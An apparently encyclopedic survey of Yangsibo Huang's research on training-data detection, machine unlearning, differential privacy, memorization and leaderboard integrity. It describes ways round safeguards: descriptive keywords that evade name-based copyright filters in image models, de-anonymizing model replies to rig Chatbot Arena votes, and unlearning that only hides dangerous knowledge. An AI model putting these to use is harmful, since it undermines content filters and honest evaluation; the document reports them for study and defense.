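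One experiment in the original paper avoided this problem. The team inserted 200 examples from each of four standard test sets into a model's training text and held back 200 others from each. Min-K% Prob scored 0.86 and the average-probability method scored 0.84, a smaller gap than on WikiMIA.

Later researchers built cleaner tests, and detectors of this type have mostly done poorly on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had published the order of their training data. For a copy saved partway through training, it compared text the model had already processed with text still to come. Min-K% Prob and five other detectors did no better than chance. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts for quality, date and vocabulary where possible, and the best of 18 detectors averaged only 0.68. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66 overall but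 0.57 on data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Curated math problems accounted for much of the better performance at later stages. Researchers still compare new methods with Min-K% Prob, as in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026).

Stronger detectors compare the model with others that were not trained on the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well such detectors can work. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model was trained on half as much data for two passes.

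*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers reran a late stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The released model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the insertions, so it was an almost perfect comparison. Using this comparison gave an AUC of 0.767 for new documents inserted once. But with a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the held-out documents, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones.

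Evidence builds up quickly over a collection, however. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. They also began to detect most cases when the training data contained between four and eight copies of a paper. An author with one article therefore has little hope of proving its use this way. A publisher with many articles has a better chance, but needs similar articles that the developer did not use and a closely matched comparison model. When the comparison was an earlier public version of OLMo 2, the number of pairs needed rose from 13 to 87.

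### Protected characters in generated images

Copyright owners may care more about what a model generates than what it was trained on. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) examines such output for 50 well-known characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa. Huang is second of ten authors and shares first-author credit with Luxi He and Weijia Shi. Characters are harder to block than copies of a particular picture because they can appear in any pose or setting.

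The team used two scores. The first counts how many of the 50 characters are recognizable in the images, as judged by GPT-4V, a model that was right 82.5 percent of the time. The second measures whether an image still has the general traits the user wanted, such as being a cartoon mouse when the user asked for Mickey Mouse. Without this second score, a system that refused every request would get a perfect result, as it would on SORRY-Bench.

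Playground v2.5, the main image model in the study, produced about 60 percent of the characters when prompted with their names. It produced about 48 percent from 60-word descriptions that left out the names, and five well-chosen keywords did almost as well. "Videogame, plumber" was enough to get Mario. The most effective keywords were those that often appeared beside the character's name in LAION, a large public set of image captions. Some descriptions also produced protected characters in OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which blocked requests that used their names. A filter that checks only for names therefore misses many cases, and a user may get a protected character without meaning to.

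OpenAI's system already rewrote users' prompts to make them more generic. Luxi He and colleagues simulated this rewriting and combined it with negative prompts, which steer an image model away from listed words. The table shows the average number of characters detected out of 50.

| Negative prompt | User asks by name | System rewrites the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
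| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting prompts alone cut the number of recognizable characters by only about half, from 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts sometimes kept identifying details, such as Mario's red cap and bushy mustache, and those that still produced the character contained more of the LAION keywords than those that didn't. Combining rewriting with the longest negative prompt worked much better, and the score for matching the user's request rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81. This combination also left fewer than five recognizable characters in each of the three other image models, but 11 in a video model.

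These figures apply only if the system already knows which character to avoid, and identifying the character is hard when a user gives only a description. The team outlined two ways to guess the character but did not build a complete system. Recognizability is only part of the legal question, since courts decide infringement case by case. None of these measures changes the model itself, so anyone with a copy can run it without them.

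### MUSE and the cost of forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Retraining without the data guarantees this but is too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers have developed cheaper approximations. In 2023, Shi and colleagues, the Min-K% team, examined an early one, in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had modified a Llama 2 model to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The team compared the Min-K% scores of about 1,000 passages before and after the change, and selected 188 whose scores had barely moved. About 5 percent of the modified model's continuations of these passages closely resembled the original story. The model also still identified Hedwig as a white owl and said that a dragon guards the bank vaults at Gringotts, though it credited the dragon to an invented "Harry Roper"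 series.

But a model can learn about Hedwig from fan sites without ever seeing the novels. To tell whether unlearning has failed, one needs to know what a model without the books would say. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, supplied that comparison. Weijia Shi led this project too, and Huang is third of ten authors and one of three lead authors. MUSE has six criteria, of which the first three concern the person whose data it is and the others concern the company running the model:

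1. The model should not reproduce the deleted text word for word.
2. It should not answer questions whose answers came from that text.
3. Nobody should be able to tell that the text was ever in the training data.
4. The model should still perform well on other material.
5. The method should work for large amounts of text.
6. It should keep working as new requests arrive.

One of the two data sets consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, randomly divided into articles to forget, articles to keep and articles that no model trains on. With the other, a model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan encyclopedia. For each set, the team fine-tuned one model on both the material to forget and the material to keep, and another only on the material to keep. Unlearning aims to make the first model behave like the second, which the team calls the retrained model.

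For the first, second and fourth criteria, the team measured how far a model's words overlap with the true text or answer. For the third, they ran Min-K% Prob on the deleted text and on text the model had never seen, and compared the results with those for the retrained model:

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

An AUC near 0 means the test easily identifies the deleted text as training data, and one near 0.5 means it can't distinguish deleted from unseen text. Near 1, the deleted text looks even less familiar than unseen text, which also reveals the attempt to remove it. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.47 on the news data. A model with an AUC of 0.001 would therefore score (0.001 − 0.47) / 0.47, or −99.8 percent, and one with 0.98 would score about +108 percent. The team counted scores between −5 and +5 percent as successful.

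Min-K% Prob works far better here than on pretraining data because the models had recently been fine-tuned on the articles. Splitting the news articles randomly also avoids WikiMIA's date problem.

The eight methods come from four ideas. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the deleted text less likely. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, does something similar but limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The team tried each of these alone, with continued training on the material to keep, and with a penalty for changing predictions on that material. Task vectors take a different approach: train the model heavily on the text to forget, record how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original. The last method, from the Harry Potter study, also trains such a model but uses it to adjust the original's predictions as it writes.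 These are the results for the news articles:

| Model | Word-for-word overlap | Knowledge of deleted articles | PrivLeak (%) | Knowledge of kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| with continued training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| with a penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
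| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| with continued training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| with a penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 in the first two columns even though it never saw the deleted articles, because some of their wording and content is predictable. A score of zero in those columns may therefore mean that unlearning has damaged the model. Gradient ascent and NPO, used alone, stopped the model from reproducing the articles but left it unable to answer the test's questions about anything else. Gradient ascent's PrivLeak score is the closest to zero, but it comes from one of these damaged models.

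Adding a penalty preserved about four-fifths of the model's knowledge of the other articles. But the model also retained much of what was meant to be removed, and Min-K% Prob could still recognize the deleted text almost perfectly. Continued training had the opposite problem, making the deleted text too improbable. The Harry Potter method did well in the first two columns but lost almost half of the knowledge to be kept, and task vectors changed little. On the novels, the privacy score closest to zero was −24.3 percent.

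The team writes that every method reduced usefulness by at least 24 percent and that task vectors were especially good at removing memorization, but the paper's results table contradicts both statements. The main conclusion still holds, because no method met all of the first four criteria on either dataset.

The stopping rule may also have affected the results on the novels. The team stopped gradient ascent and NPO after ten epochs, or at the first epoch when the model's knowledge of the kept material fell below the retrained model's. On the novels, the model's score started below that level, at 66.9 against 74.5, so those runs probably ended after one epoch. More training might have removed more of the books, though the model's usefulness was already falling sharply.

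For the last two criteria, the team tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without the additions. The models became less useful as the team increased the deleted news from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when they split the larger amount into four successive requests. They concluded that current methods were "not yet ready for meaningful usage or deployment in real-world scenarios".

### After MUSE

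MUSE has become a standard test, but critics doubt how much such tests can establish. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) argues that features shared by many benchmarks can make a method look like an advance when it isn't. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports promising results on MUSE's news data but draws no firm conclusions from them, because the evaluation checks only a very small share of the sentences the model is supposed to forget. This is a serious limit because the few passages that survive may be exactly the ones the owner objects to.

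Inconsistent measurement is another obstacle. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put 13 unlearning methods into one framework so that researchers could compare them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a further benchmark that tests whether a model can still reach deleted facts through multi-step reasoning and whether someone can recover them.

Unlearning methods have improved on some of MUSE's measures. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) describes a method that uses small specialized models to keep compute low, and it matches or beats earlier methods on the news data. The goal was to test financial forecasts on past events without letting the model use its knowledge of what happened next. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also uses MUSE, and addresses a problem outside the six criteria,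 which is how to make unlearning survive when the weights are stored at lower precision to save memory.

Huang also co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) with a large group of researchers and legal scholars.

Unlearning is also used to remove dangerous knowledge, and here too success can be superficial. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), with Huang as third of six authors, found that current methods often hide such knowledge without removing it. This fits the durability study, where models regained suppressed abilities after unrelated training. Florian Tramèr, the fifth author, had helped break InstaHide in 2020 and was one of the three researchers who showed that a classifier could beat the detectors on WikiMIA without querying a model.

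## Research at Google

While still at Princeton, Huang held two student posts at Google. According to Huang's CV, both were hosted by Badih Ghazi and Chiyuan Zhang, who was later a co-author of MUSE. From October 2022 to May 2023, Huang worked remotely and part-time on differentially private training with sparse gradients. From May to December 2023, Huang worked in Mountain View on label differential privacy, which protects the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. This second post led to *LabelDP-Pro*, a 2024 conference paper on which Huang is second of six authors. The papers from both posts list their authors alphabetically, so Huang's position does not indicate how much Huang contributed.

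### Private training for large embedding tables

A recommendation model can't calculate directly with a product's ID or an advertisement's category, so it uses an embedding table with one row of numbers for each possible value, much like a language model's word table. For some features the table has millions of rows, but each training step changes only the rows used in the current batch. If each of 2,048 examples looks up one row in a table of a million, at least 99.8 percent of the rows have a gradient of zero. Software and specialized chips save time by skipping those rows.

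DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, shrinks each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise makes the zero entries nonzero, so the computer has to update all million rows.

Adding noise only to the rows in use would be fast, but the list of those rows would still leak, as in the 2022 attack on private text. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, proposed two ways to choose rows without giving the list away. Huang is second of seven authors. The simpler method, DP-FEST, picks the most common rows before training starts, using public statistics or a private count. The other, DP-AdaFEST, chooses again for every batch:

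1. Count how many examples in the batch use each row, limiting how much any one example can add to the counts.
2. Add noise to the counts.
3. Drop every row whose noisy count is below a threshold.
4. Add noise to the gradients of the remaining rows, and update only those.

Steps 2 and 4 both draw on the data, so both cost some privacy. If σ₁ is the noise level for the counts and σ₂ the level for the gradients, together they protect as well as a single round of noise at level

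σ = (σ₁⁻² + σ₂⁻²)^(−1/2)

The counts can tolerate much more noise than the gradients, and accuracy was best with σ₁ five or ten times as large as σ₂. At five times, choosing the rows requires a σ₂ only about 2 percent higher than in ordinary DP-SGD.

The team tested the methods on Criteo-Kaggle, a set of about 45 million ad impressions, where a model predicts whether a user will click. DP-AdaFEST made the gradient more than 500,000 times smaller than under DP-SGD, and the AUC fell by less than 0.005. Using both methods together made the gradient more than a million times smaller. The reduction was much less on text because a vocabulary has far fewer entries. The table compares DP-AdaFEST with LoRA, a common and efficient form of fine-tuning, on two older language models.

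| Accuracy lost compared with DP-SGD | LoRA, 50,000-word vocabulary | DP-AdaFEST, 50,000-word vocabulary | DP-AdaFEST, 250,000-word vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.9× smaller | 14.6× smaller | 17.2× smaller |
| 0.005 | 23.6× | 53.9× | 64.8× |
| 0.01 | 47.3× | 53.9× | 152.9× |

These figures describe the size of the embedding gradient. Training time also depends on the rest of the network, so a gradient a million times smaller doesn't make training a million times faster. The model also learns little about rare values, because a row that few examples use seldom passes the threshold. The privacy calculation assumes that each example enters a batch independently at random, but the code shuffled the data and split it into batches of fixed size. Researchers commonly make this simplification, and it doesn't favor any of the methods compared, but it means that the stated privacy level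 isn't strictly guaranteed for the trained models.

### Protecting a record or a person

DP-SGD normally protects individual training examples, although one person may have contributed hundreds. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied how to protect all of a person's examples together. Huang is third in another alphabetical author list but is marked as the lead author on Huang's page.

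Differential privacy compares a training algorithm A on two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one unit. For every set S of possible results, it requires

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a unit. If the unit is one email, people with more emails get a weaker guarantee. When ε is 1, adding or removing one email can multiply the probability of any result by up to about 2.7, ignoring δ. For someone with ten emails, the simplest bound multiplies ε by ten, which raises that factor to about 22,000. In the Enron emails, half of the senders have two messages or fewer, but one has 5,049.

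One remedy is to keep at most k records from each person and add enough noise to cover all k. Another is to draw people at random instead of records, average each person's gradient, and limit the length of that average. Both worsen the model's performance. With up to ten emails per sender, a small GPT-2 model's perplexity rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, keeping only five emails per sender lowered it to 34.3, because the smaller cap required less noise. The team also tried an algorithm with the best known theoretical guarantee. Its proof assumes that all records come from the same distribution, and the team concluded that such assumptions may be too restrictive for real use.

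### The full-time post

The August 2024 version of that paper still lists Huang at Princeton. A study of memorization was first posted in October, and a version from late November or later lists Huang at Google and notes that Huang did part of the work as a Princeton doctoral student. These affiliations, and the double affiliation on the December 2024 durability study, suggest that Huang moved in the second half of 2024. That date is rough because authors may keep an old affiliation for a while or update it in a revision.

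Huang's most recent dated first-hand statement is a September 2025 copy of Huang's page. It lists the New York post but not a group, and it doesn't establish where Huang works at the end of 2026.

### Memorization and reasoning

The same page mentions a recent interest in what memorization means for a model's abilities. Huang had earlier studied memorization mostly as a leak to detect or prevent. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that solves a logic puzzle has worked out the answer or remembered a similar puzzle. Chulin Xie is the first of the paper's nine authors and Huang the second; Zhang and Ghazi are also coauthors.

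They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. Ann must be the knight, because if she were lying, Bob would be a knight and his claim that she is one too would be true. If Bob instead says "at least one of us is a knave", the puzzle is just as hard, but now Ann is the knave and Bob the knight. A model that has memorized the first answer will get the second puzzle wrong.

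The team wrote software that generates puzzles for two to eight people, solves them, and makes small changes of this kind. They defined a memorization score:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after they are changed. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 50 of those in their changed form, its consistency ratio is about 0.56. Its memorization score is 0.40, because it solves 40 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

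They then fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, in most cases on 1,000 puzzles of one size. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles, and memorization scores on eight-person puzzles were around 0.5. But the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen, and training on one size usually helped with the others. GPT-4o mini had solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no explanations, it solved 52 percent of new ones.

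The score's formula shows how memorization and reasoning can grow together. Suppose a model at first solves 20 puzzles out of 100 and fails 16 of those when they are changed, for a score of 0.16. Later it solves 90 and fails 45 of those when they are changed, for a score of 0.45. By this measure it has memorized more, but it can also solve 45 puzzles in both forms, up from 4. In the experiments, the score also rose during training, while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after a change fell.

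An experiment with wrong answers gives further evidence that the models learned more than a list of solutions. The team changed at least one person's identity in every training answer, and Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles. Most of these answers were still partly right, which probably explains why the model could learn from them. GPT-4o mini didn't improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

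The memorization score measures memorization only indirectly, because a model that reasons unreliably can also solve a puzzle and then fail a variant without having memorized anything. The gap in scores between training puzzles and new ones is better evidence, and the fine-tuned models generally had higher scores on the puzzles they had trained on. Some failures also had another cause. When Chulin Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, and they suggest that the models couldn't set aside the usual idea of a knight as honest.

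dblp's *Yangsibo Huang*, a page in a bibliography of computer science, lists two related projects from these months. *Unlearn and Burn* (October 2024), with Huang first of ten authors, deals with malicious unlearning requests that destroy a model's accuracy. *MATH-Perturb* (February 2025), with Huang fourteenth of 18, tests models on altered math problems.

### Protecting a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, and picks the better of the replies from two unnamed models. The vote is fair only if users can't tell which model wrote which reply. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that users often could. Models have recognizable writing habits, and the team identified a chosen model's replies with more than 95 percent accuracy. A dishonest voter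 could use this to promote one model or push down a rival.

The team tested the effect only in a simulation built on 1.67 million past votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The paper's text says such a move always takes fewer than 1,000, but its results include two exceptions. The operators knew of no attempt to do this on the real site.

Huang and three colleagues told the operators in August 2024, and the two groups then worked on defenses together. Since a patient attacker with enough money could always hire people to vote, they aimed to make manipulation expensive. They modeled its cost as

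cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the three c terms are the costs of an account, an action and the tool that recognizes the model. Without defenses, only the cost of the tool matters, which the team estimated at no more than $440. The site already had bot protection, rate limits, detection of malicious users and a filter for votes in which a reply included its model's name. During the collaboration, the operators began adding logins, which raise the cost of an account, and reCAPTCHA, which raises the cost of each action.

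Rate limits work better if they count prompts as well as votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes in the simulation but about 206,000 prompts, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears. At 100 prompts per account, that would require 2,060 accounts.

The team also proposed a statistical test that compares each user's votes with normal voting. It caught attackers who voted randomly whenever their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. To catch the second group, the site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for users who copy its errors. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers. Another proposal, giving less weight to repeated prompts, would add about $2.20 to the cost of each action. It may fail against a company promoting its own model, because the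 company has other ways to recognize that model's replies.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that the problem persists. Using data from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was later renamed, it finds the rankings vulnerable to strategic voting, strategic prompts, and strategic choices about which models to enter. Logins and CAPTCHAs do little to prevent the last of these. However, the paper's dataset is smaller than the full leaderboard, and its main results assume that voters can identify the models.

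Huang is listed first among the 13 authors on the 2025 study. According to its contribution statement, Huang had the original idea, ran the main identification experiments and the vote simulations, and wrote the first draft with Milad Nasr. Nicholas Carlini, Huang's critic in the 2020 dispute over InstaHide, suggested logins and rate limits, and he and Florian Tramèr suggested the simulations. Carlini and Huang also worked together on the durability study, which came out a month earlier.

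### Private training at scale, and Gemini

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and amount of training, so developers can use small training runs to plan larger ones. The usual formulas don't fit private training, because the noise added for privacy changes the best training choices. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed formulas for the trade-off between computing power, privacy and performance. Huang is the second of 12 authors.

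Google then used this framework, with three modifications, for *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy. Huang thus co-authored research behind the model, but that doesn't show that Huang worked on the model itself. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2 (2019). The last two rows, which measure how much of a model's writing is factually correct, come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

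| Test (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma scores closer to GPT-2 than to Gemma 3 on most of these tests, and it does especially badly on trivia. The privacy method probably causes this directly, because limiting what a model can learn from any single example also makes it harder to learn facts that few examples mention. But privacy may not explain the whole gap if VaultGemma and Gemma 3 also differ in other ways.

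Google also credits Huang as a contributor to Gemini 2.5, a family of models it released in 2025. More than 3,000 people took part, including engineers and operations staff. The credits give only names, so they don't show what Huang did, for how long, or how much it mattered, and they don't support descriptions of Huang as a "core contributor" who worked on Gemini's reasoning.
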